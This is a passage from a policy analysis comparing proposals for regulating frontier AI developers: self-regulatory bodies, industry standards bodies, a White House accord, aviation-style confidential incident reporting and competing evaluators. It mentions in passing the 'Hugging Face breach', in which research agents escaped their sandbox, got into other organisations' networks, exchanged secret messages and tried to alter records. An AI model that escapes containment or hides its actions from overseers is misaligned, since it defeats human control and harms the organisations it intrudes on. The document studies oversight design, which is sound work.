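Thomas published the most detailed plan for an AI version on 30 July, shortly after the Hugging Face breach. Any company that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations would have to join. The supervisor, rather than the body, would update that threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what a model can do, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. The supervisor could also require a company to join if it had arranged its affairs to avoid membership. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would not get a vote.

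Thomas would turn the part of CAISI that tests frontier models into the supervisor, as a regulator within the Commerce Department. The SEC knows how to supervise private regulators but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A new agency would be cleaner but could take years to set up.

Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three on the body's board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The developers would elect their governors jointly, so that no company could treat a seat as its own. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this protection very important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board would be the only part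 of the system that a new administration couldn't replace.

Thomas expects a body left to itself would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor request a rule on a given subject by a legal deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Suppose that after the Hugging Face breach, the supervisor had wanted a rule on models that leave their test environments. The body's technical staff would have drafted one with help from engineers on loan from the developers, and the board would have voted on it. The supervisor would then have approved the draft or sent it back. If the body had stalled, the supervisor could have written the rule without the developers, and Thomas is counting on their wish to avoid that.

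This procedure could close the gap over near misses without a new law, but it would probably be slower than Thomas's April plan, which would have let minor updates take effect at once, as they do at FINRA. The July plan requires the supervisor to approve all new rules, because courts don't let a private body make binding law without government approval.

Enforcement would resemble FINRA's. Examiners would audit a developer's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models used only by their developer would have to pass safety evaluations. This requirement would have covered the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible for the breach. If a developer contested a finding, it and the body would first try to agree on a remedy. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspensions to the government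 supervisor.

The part of the plan most relevant to reporting is a standing committee of safety officers, designated by each developer, that could raise new risks directly with the board. Thomas borrows the idea from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. Officers who sign off on evaluations might also need a licence from the developers' body, which would make them personally accountable and remain valid if they changed employers. Under this plan, a safety officer at OpenAI would have had a channel for reporting the break-outs that preceded the Hugging Face breach to someone outside the company, and a reason to use it, because their licence would have been at stake.

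But the developer would still pay the officers, and if it could dismiss them, it could make that direct line risky to use. The committee would therefore depend on strong whistleblower protections, which Thomas listed in April among the safeguards that a body with so few members would need.

A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a share of spending on computing. Because the cost would fall on everyone who uses AI on American servers, no single developer could threaten to stop paying. Google would be an unusual case because it both sells computing and trains frontier models.

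### Where Google, Hassabis and Bessent differ

Thomas's plan followed several similar but vaguer ones. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called for a standards body on FINRA's model in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC (the article also ran in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

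| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal oversight, with no agency named | The SEC |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, until the supervisor replaces it with a capability test | 10^26 operations, until a federal standards institute or the body replaces it | Scores on benchmarks that the body chooses | Not reported |
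| Board | Independent majority; developers elect the rest | Independent and industry directors, in no stated ratio | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Money | Levy on computing providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Checks before release | Compulsory evaluations, including for models in internal use | Developer attests that it followed its own framework; yearly outside audits | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release, compulsory later | Undecided |

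These plans differ on who decides which developers must report. Hassabis would let the body set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, and Google would allow the body to write the definition. Thomas's warning about members choosing a definition that suits themselves applies to both.

Google's plan for audits has a more specific weakness. To protect the company's secrets, auditors would receive predefined, standardised documents, such as model cards. An auditor who saw only such documents would have had little chance of finding the break-outs recorded in OpenAI's logs. The company could also respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the body in confidence. Google presents these audits as a first stage, with substantive tests to follow once standards exist, but it sets no date for those tests.

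Hassabis's plan ties scrutiny to release, so a model that never left the company would not go through the 30-day review. The Hugging Face breach began with this kind of model. But Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough, which goes well beyond collecting reports.

Google wants a national framework that covers incident reporting, but neither its paper nor Hassabis's essay lists reportable events or gives a deadline or form for reports. Both are mainly about testing models, and they leave reporting, among other things, for the new body to work out. That is consistent with the argument that experts should fill in the details, but it means there are no reporting rules yet to compare with the FRONTIER Act's.

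The heads of rivals Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised Hassabis's proposal within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI otherwise broadly agree, including on outside testing before release.

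The companies also had motives besides safety. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported that both companies thought the government had overreacted. A standing body with published rules would make such interventions more predictable, which gives developers a reason to support it even if its rules are fairly strict. But it appeals to them as a dependable route to release, and candid reporting about failures may not help them release models.

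### The form without a supervisor

Bessent's idea got as far as a draft executive order. It called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen it, cited in The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Huang informally advises President Trump, so the two executives' opposition may explain the lack of support.

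The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further, according to 李. The companies had wanted federal oversight and were now planning to do without it. In its June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI had said that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

One clear advantage of an unsupervised body is that it needs no permission to start. Congress has passed none of the bills, but an industry body could begin collecting reports while they are still in committee. It could also test definitions of an incident and discard the ones that don't work, so a later law would start from tested definitions.

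The industry already has a modest example. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and every major American developer except xAI now belongs. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws that someone could exploit;
- threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it;
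- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

The flaw in the package software that let OpenAI's agents out of their sandbox seems to count as a vulnerability. OpenAI's slowness to notice its own agents fits the list less well, although other developers probably had more to learn from that than from a single software bug. Nobody outside the Forum can check how much its members share. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation, because it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

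The planned successor is more ambitious. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Of the developers' plans, it has the least public authority behind it but the most explicit role in incident reporting. 李 reports that it would write standards for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside tests before release, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made.

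Much about the Authority is unsettled, including whether it would test models itself and how it would divide testing with CAISI. The working group doesn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they could be added later if their models reached the threshold. If incident reporting covered only the same developers, the Authority would have missed one of the summer's cases, because Meta was among the companies whose systems got into other organisations' networks.

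The Authority appears not to have launched, as no opening had been announced by early December. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They were then still discussing who might lead it and hadn't approached some of the people on their list.

The same companies have also made separate promises to the government. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and it describes four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team and an external auditor each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes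 sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies and the White House added dates on 3 December, CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for controls that monitor models, including for unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

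These steps could improve reporting inside each company. An internal team accountable to a board committee might have taken OpenAI's early warnings more seriously. But none of the four layers sends reports to rivals, government agencies or the public, and the signatories agreed only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, so the six companies could produce findings that nobody can compare. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

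### Who pays, and who chooses the board

Any body funded by the developers invites the suspicion that it will go easy on them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make this case in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They compare such a body with credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. The public lost trust in this arrangement in the financial crisis of 2008, when highly rated securities turned out to be bad.

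The comparison with rating agencies fits some of the plans much better than others. An issuer that disliked its rating could take its business to another agency, so each agency had a reason to be generous. A brokerage firm can't leave FINRA for a more lenient regulator, and a developer couldn't leave Thomas's body or withhold the levy. The companies behind the Standards Authority could presumably leave it or cut its budget. The closest match is the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Google's yearly audits have the same problem in their first stage.

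Compulsory fees don't fully remove the conflict. In April 2025 FINRA's board approved a $50 million rebate to member firms after a surplus the year before (FINRA, 2025). FINRA says the rebate won't affect its ability to regulate, and the sum is only about 4 per cent of its budget. Still, members who get unspent money back have a direct interest in their regulator spending less. The minimum levy in Thomas's plan is a sensible protection against this, since it would stop members from underfunding the body even if they persuaded the board to try.

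FINRA's other safeguard is its majority of public governors. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a majority is enough, because of what they call "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from public priorities. Thomas's method of appointment could make the drift worse, because a new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants this so that the industry respects the people who judge it, but it would also let the developers block anyone they thought too hostile. After several rounds of appointments, the independent majority would consist of people the developers had found acceptable. The supervisor could veto a candidate but couldn't propose a tougher one.

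The shortage of experts adds to the difficulty. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is listed as a possible scientific adviser to the Standards Authority, according to 李. She would bring the knowledge such a body needs, but few organisations besides METR could investigate the next breach independently.

Nguyen and colleagues would rather separate the work than rely on the board. They divide it into three functions with separate finances:

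- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment for testing. Developers would fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks, so that different evaluators' results were comparable.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Public-interest institutions would do it, for example the research organisation RAND together with a civil-liberties group.

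They would also have each company commit funding and model access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. At present, companies grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood were similar.

The same division would work for reporting. Someone independent of the developers would define what counts as an incident, the developers would pay for the portal and the common form, and an outside institution would investigate serious cases. California's experience suggests that the definition matters most, because a narrow one left the state with nothing to investigate. But the work of defining incidents would then depend on public or charitable money. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source for it, and Congress has so far been reluctant to pay even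 for the FRONTIER Act's small office.

They also raise a problem that FINRA has never faced. A body with early access to every developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and a store of candid incident reports would be nearly as attractive. They propose three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, findings that only the developer concerned can see, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A fourth level would be useful for incident reports, so that developers could learn of a flaw without learning which rival had reported it.

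Critics also object that developers help define what counts as an AI problem, as Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* says of Google. Google's paper would define frontier models by whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it leaves loss of control off that list. A reporting rule based on that list might cover criminal misuse of a model but not a model that escapes without anyone's help.

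*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who might gain from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. It notes that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year. Thomas cites a similar retreat by Anthropic as a reason to make the rules compulsory. The two sides therefore agree on the evidence but disagree about whether a supervisor who can rewrite the rules is enough protection.

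Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the rules will be strict in ways that suit the largest. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, eNCA reported. Thomas answers this kind of objection by arguing that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out. That reply covers only cost, but Gomez was also asking who gets to take part, and the Authority's three founders are all American companies that compete with Cohere.

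### Making members report

A supervised body would have legal power to enforce its rules, but it would still have to choose to use that power against its own members. Thomas expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule costs some companies more than others, so someone always gains from enforcing it. This is plausible for tests before release, where a rival's delay is worth money. It is less convincing for incident reports. Several developers had models break into other organisations' systems in the same summer, and a company that pressed for harsh treatment of OpenAI would have set a precedent that could be used against it. FINRA has thousands of members, most of whom lose nothing when it punishes one of them. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, who would expect to deal with each other again and so would have more reason to be lenient.

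Thomas's remedy is to let the supervisor act directly against a developer, and to penalise the body if it neglects its duty to enforce. This only works if the supervisor can detect the neglect, which would require its own copy of the incident reports and enough expert staff to notice when the body had failed to act on a serious one. A supervised body would therefore reduce the government's need for scarce engineers but not eliminate it, and a Commerce Department office as thinly resourced as the one in the FRONTIER Act would be a weak supervisor.

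A body without a government supervisor lacks even this check. Stan notes that the Standards Authority's founders haven't said what enforcement powers it would have. A private body can normally expel a member or publish its name, but expulsion would end reports from the company that most needed watching. The accord creates no legal duty, and Trump described it as morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for binding international rules in place of "voluntary standards from the industry". 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions mainly in response to public worry.

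Altman told a conference in September that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to eNCA. But after OpenAI's silence over the German website, goodwill alone seems unlikely to produce such a culture.

Thomas suggests a way to give an unsupervised body some power over developers before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the developers and shield it from antitrust liability. The body would then write guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that complied. Thomas proposes this for testing guidelines, but the body could set a reporting rule the same way. Developers that wanted government contracts would then have to report their failures,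 though those that sold little to the government could still decline to take part.

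## The case for a neutral recipient that cannot punish

The FRONTIER Act and Thomas's plan both send safety reports to people who can penalise the companies that file them. Critics think this discourages the most useful reports, because people don't confess to someone who can fine them. They argue that a body meant for learning should collect reports, study them and warn other companies, while a separate regulator handles punishment and finds its own evidence.

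Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if it thinks they will reflect badly on its work. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less to lose from bad news.

The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the space agency NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### How the aviation system works

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

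The FAA launched its own reporting programme in April 1975. On an early form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action if someone reported an incident within five days. That August it agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead. It had recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure now in force:

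1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an unsafe event or condition on a form. An airline can also forward reports from its internal system.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and either the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, with the names left in. If it describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and promptly alerts the FAA and others.
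3. An analyst may contact the reporter for more detail, using an identification strip attached to the form. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter has the only proof of who filed.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and publishes its findings.

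The FAA grants two kinds of protection. It will not use the reports, or anything derived from them, to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, such as a witness, it can still formally find that the person broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension on four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime or an accident, or shown that the person is unfit for the job. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must have reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

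These conditions are fairly strict. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction not as easy* describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears appeals, accepted that a pilot had not acted deliberately but still refused to call the conduct inadvertent. The waiver also has value only because the FAA might learn of a violation anyway, and the same is true in economic models of self-reporting. ASRS therefore needs a regulator with real powers alongside it, both to give people a reason to report and to act on what NASA learns. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, NASA received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alert bulletins in the system's first quarter, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins.

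People have filed more than two million reports since then, including over 106,000 in 2023, and NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The volume is a slightly misleading measure of trust in NASA, because most reporters have already told their employer. NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimates that airlines forward about 107,000 of the roughly 126,000 reports ASRS now receives each year.

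The number of reports is also a weak measure of how dangerous flying is. It rose by 52 per cent between 2020 and 2023, which NASA took as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But air traffic recovered from the pandemic in those years, and the count alone can't show whether pilots made more mistakes, flew more or became more candid. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the reports as a valid statistical sample. They can show that a hazard exists and how a crew got into trouble, but not how common the hazard is. For the same reason, a count of voluntary AI reports would be a poor way to rank developers, since the company with the most reports might be the most honest.

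### Why most railroads stayed out

In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, began testing a similar scheme, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA again receives the reports and removes the names. It then sends each report to a team of managers, union representatives and a government inspector, who look for the cause and recommend a fix.

C3RS protects reporters from their employer as well as from the regulator, which is more protection than ASRS offers. But this means a railroad must sign an agreement before its staff can take part, whereas pilots can report to NASA through ASRS without their airline's permission.

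By August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 American railroads had joined, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). They employed about 23 per cent of eligible workers, and none of the seven largest freight railroads was among them. GAO asked 14 railroads outside the scheme, four of which had left it, for their reasons:

- Ten, including the seven largest, already had internal reporting systems.
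- Six had concerns about the protection from discipline, in some cases because employees might report an incident just to escape punishment.
- Five thought the information would come too late, since NASA holds each report for at least 30 days to protect the reporter.
- Five doubted that reports would stay confidential. A small railroad pointed out that it had so few employees and incidents that people could guess who had reported.

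One of the largest railroads left after the pilot because running two systems duplicated work. BLET, a union for locomotive engineers, instead says that the large railroads want to keep the power to discipline workers. It also notes that Amtrak and some smaller lines have accepted the scheme. The railroads are probably right that an internal system can fix their own problems faster, but United Airlines had an internal report before the TWA crash, and it didn't help the TWA crew.

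Joining didn't guarantee useful reports either. One passenger railroad had received five in about three years, and a small freight railroad had received one. A review team elsewhere got a report that read, in full, "I was speeding". NASA tries to phone people who file such reports. Over one year, 73 per cent of reports needed a call, and about 60 per cent of the calls succeeded.

All the largest freight railroads promised to join in March 2023, after a derailment in Ohio released toxic gas. CBS News reported that none had fully joined two and a half years after the derailment, although Norfolk Southern and BNSF had started partial trials. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants in August 2026, one fewer than in March of that year. It lists Norfolk Southern only as a pilot and doesn't list BNSF. The 2022 figure was 23 because it counted six lines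 under one owner separately. Counted the same way as the new list, membership rose from 18 to 21 in four years, which is still a tiny share of the industry.

A trial at one large railroad shows why a promise of confidentiality may not be enough. It covered three terminals and was due to last a year, as long as earlier safety schemes that the railroad had started and then dropped. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found that employees distrusted the trial and often left out details that reviewers needed. Each terminal had its own review team, and the teams shared little with each other. One team corrected some outdated terminology at its own terminal but didn't propose a wider correction. When researchers asked, the team agreed that other sites probably had the same problem.

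CBS News cites studies that found C3RS reduced accidents by about 20 per cent. Railroads that volunteer may have been improving anyway, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, the scheme seems to work where managers want it, though having NASA receive the reports did not persuade the others.

A bill before Congress would require the largest freight railroads and Amtrak to take part in a safety reporting scheme for two years, but the industry's main association opposes it, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. Congress could similarly require AI developers to join a reporting scheme while leaving each employee free to decide whether to report.

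### Who could receive AI reports, and from whom

NASA has the procedures and the reputation, but its ASRS analysts are experts in aviation, not AI. The contract for processing ASRS reports costs about $3 million a year, which by Thomas's estimate would pay for three good AI engineers. METR understands the models and can't fine anyone, but it has so far depended on developers to invite it in. A new body could copy the NTSB, which investigates accidents without regulating anyone, but building one would take time.

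CAISI looks like the best existing candidate because it tests advanced models and isn't a regulator. It would lose the second advantage under Thomas's plan, which turns part of it into the supervisor. Even under the FRONTIER Act, it would share a department with the official who imposes fines. Congress would need to place the regulator outside that department, or at least bar CAISI from passing reports to the regulator.

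ASRS gives pilots a reason to report, because doing so may let them keep their licence. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired, or being sued for revealing secrets. A waiver like the FAA's would help with neither. Only their employer or Congress could remove those fears, and employers can be slow to volunteer, as the railroads were.

Companies, on the other hand, hold the logs needed to explain an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers report safety information, and only those that contribute receive it from the others. Each developer could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. But a company can't report what its managers have overlooked, as OpenAI's may have overlooked the warnings before the Hugging Face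 breach.

The airlines' practice suggests a way to use both sources. A developer could automatically forward a copy of every internal incident report to the neutral body, and an employee who thought the company had ignored something could write to it directly. ASRS's exceptions would also divide AI events sensibly. The Hugging Face breach did damage, so a report of it would go to investigators and name OpenAI. The earlier escapes from test environments were closer to near misses, so reports of them would be protected.

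### Hiding a name when there are only five

Kolt and colleagues propose that an incident report describe the dangerous behaviour but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. This would protect most trade secrets, but not the developer's identity. They concede that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran, and the United States has only about five frontier laboratories.

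If NASA's analysts had to anonymise a report of the Hugging Face breach, they would have to remove both companies' names, the ExploitGym exercises, the dates and the number of agents. They could still warn that agents had escaped a sandbox through a flaw in the software that supplied code packages, and a rival could use that warning to check its own sandbox the same day. But it would be hard to explain why OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents without describing the sequence of events, which would identify the company.

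One partial solution is for the recipient to publish in two stages. It could describe the technical flaw at once, as NASA does with urgent hazards, and hold the fuller account until it had several similar cases to combine. With so few companies, this might take months, during which others could repeat the mistake. Hiding an employee's identity from their own employer would be even harder, because only a few people may have worked on the test.

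Legal protection therefore matters more in AI than in aviation. A company that everyone recognises is still safe from fines if regulators may not use its report or anything derived from it. Kolt and colleagues propose giving rivals anonymised reports while letting trusted government bodies see the names. This is compatible with a neutral recipient as long as the named version stays with that recipient. It would also be wise to keep reports out of lawsuits, as US law already does for hospitals that report to patient safety organisations. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. No law can protect a company's reputation in the same way, and a developer preparing to launch a product may care more about its reputation than about a fine of $1 million.

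### Would it work for AI at all?

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard but doubt that AI can copy it. They note that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes and hardly exist in the AI industry. Rail unions raised a similar objection, telling the Federal Railroad Administration that employees would trust C3RS less if a railroad could join without a union's signature. In *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), the agency still declined to require those signatures, because several railroads already run the scheme without them. Both sides may be right, since a scheme can function without a union and still receive fewer reports. AI developers' staff could at least elect colleagues to a review team.

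Competition is a more serious obstacle. Developers already withhold many details about their models that others may need to learn from a failure. Airlines compete too, but they use the same airports and air traffic controllers, so a pilot can report a confusing instruction without giving a rival anything of value. Developers could also report some AI failures without revealing trade secrets, such as flaws in widely used sandbox software, and a new scheme could sensibly start with those. Companies are much less likely to volunteer reports of failures that stem from how they trained their models.

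Wei and Heim also worry that if AI companies had the same close relationship with their regulator that airlines have with the FAA, they could capture it. Separating the recipient of reports from the regulator reduces this danger, because companies gain less from capturing a body that can't relax rules. The recipient could still soften its published findings so that companies keep reporting. METR and Redwood admitted that wanting future invitations had similarly affected some of their judgement calls.

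Finally, general-purpose AI can cause harm in almost any sector, and the people who notice it may be hospital staff, bank customers or users at home. ASRS has separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, who all work in aviation. A neutral body for frontier developers could avoid most of this problem by collecting only failures that happen inside the companies, such as escapes from a sandbox. A hospital that received dangerous advice from a model would then have to report it elsewhere.

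## The case for several bodies instead of one

Some critics object to giving a single organisation the job of collecting safety reports, whether the government, the developers or a neutral agency would run it. That organisation might fail, or the industry might capture it, and any mistake it made about what counts as an incident would apply everywhere. They add that nobody yet knows the right rules, so it would be unwise to try only one set.

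Under the July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. If the Secretary doesn't believe a warning, no other department can act on the same grounds. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary on the June draft, Bullock (2026) observes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock still sees value in putting the legal powers in place, because the Trump administration may become more willing to use them as it sees more evidence of serious risks.

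Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that set rules early may entrench bad policy, while those that wait leave people exposed. Governments could learn faster if several bodies tried different rules at once and someone compared the results.

### Separate evaluators for separate dangers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against copying FINRA, citing the history of self-regulation in finance. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC in reserve, a role that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. Courts have recently favored more SEC oversight too. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court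 concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track process to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case.

The more power a private body has over companies, the more closely the government must supervise it, and that supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Under Thomas's plan, for example, every new rule had to wait for the supervisor's approval.

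The Cato Institute proposes that Congress charter several private evaluation bodies, each under an agency that already deals with the danger that body evaluates. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would keep them all informed about new capabilities, decide which models the system covers and set a minimum standard for evaluations. The private bodies would do research, testing and auditing. Only a federal agency could compel disclosure, impose a penalty or block a release on its own authority. A private body could make such a decision only if a federal agency promptly reviewed it before it took effect. The evaluators would also audit one another, which could expose a lenient one.

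Dividing the work among several bodies makes good use of existing expertise. A health agency that already employs biologists is more likely than a new AI office with a few staff to notice a poor test for biological weapons risk.

The plan works less well for loss of control. The Cato Institute counts this among the real risks of frontier AI but doesn't name an agency to handle it, and no existing agency is an obvious choice. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack in its effects, so it would presumably have gone to the evaluator under CISA. That evaluator could have dealt with the flaw in the package software, but it might have considered the agents' secret messages to one another and their efforts to alter the records outside its remit. CAISI could take on loss of control itself, though it would then need to do much more than coordinate the others. The plan also deals mainly with testing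 models and doesn't specify who would receive incident reports.

### A market of licensed verifiers

Several evaluators could also each cover all the dangers and compete for developers' business. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations would work this way. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two verifiers could therefore use different methods on different developers, and others could copy whichever worked better. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman of Fathom praises the prospect of a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

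Whether competition improves the verifiers depends on what they compete to offer. Bullock warns that in Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete to cause the least trouble. Only the possibility of a lawsuit after something went wrong would discourage a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

The FRONTIER Act largely removes lawsuits as a check on verifiers. According to the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require.

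Instead, the bill relies on the threat that a verifier will lose its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model that the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make that fix. This exception is well designed because it gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

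But the threat may not be credible in a market this small. Only a few companies would count as very large developers, so there might be work for only two or three verifiers. An official who closed one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it. The bill would require GAO to report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary market of private bodies. The government would authorise as many as it saw fit, and a developer could join one or stay under the ordinary law. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) when customers misused its models. It would still be liable under other laws, such as civil rights and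 consumer protection law. Ball also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

Ball also prefers to regulate companies rather than models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. A certifier could then examine everything a company builds, including models used only internally, such as the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But the reward for joining is protection from misuse claims, which would not have helped OpenAI in that case because no customer misused anything. A developer worried mostly about its own agents escaping would have little reason to join, and a reckless one could stay out.

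### State laws as experiments

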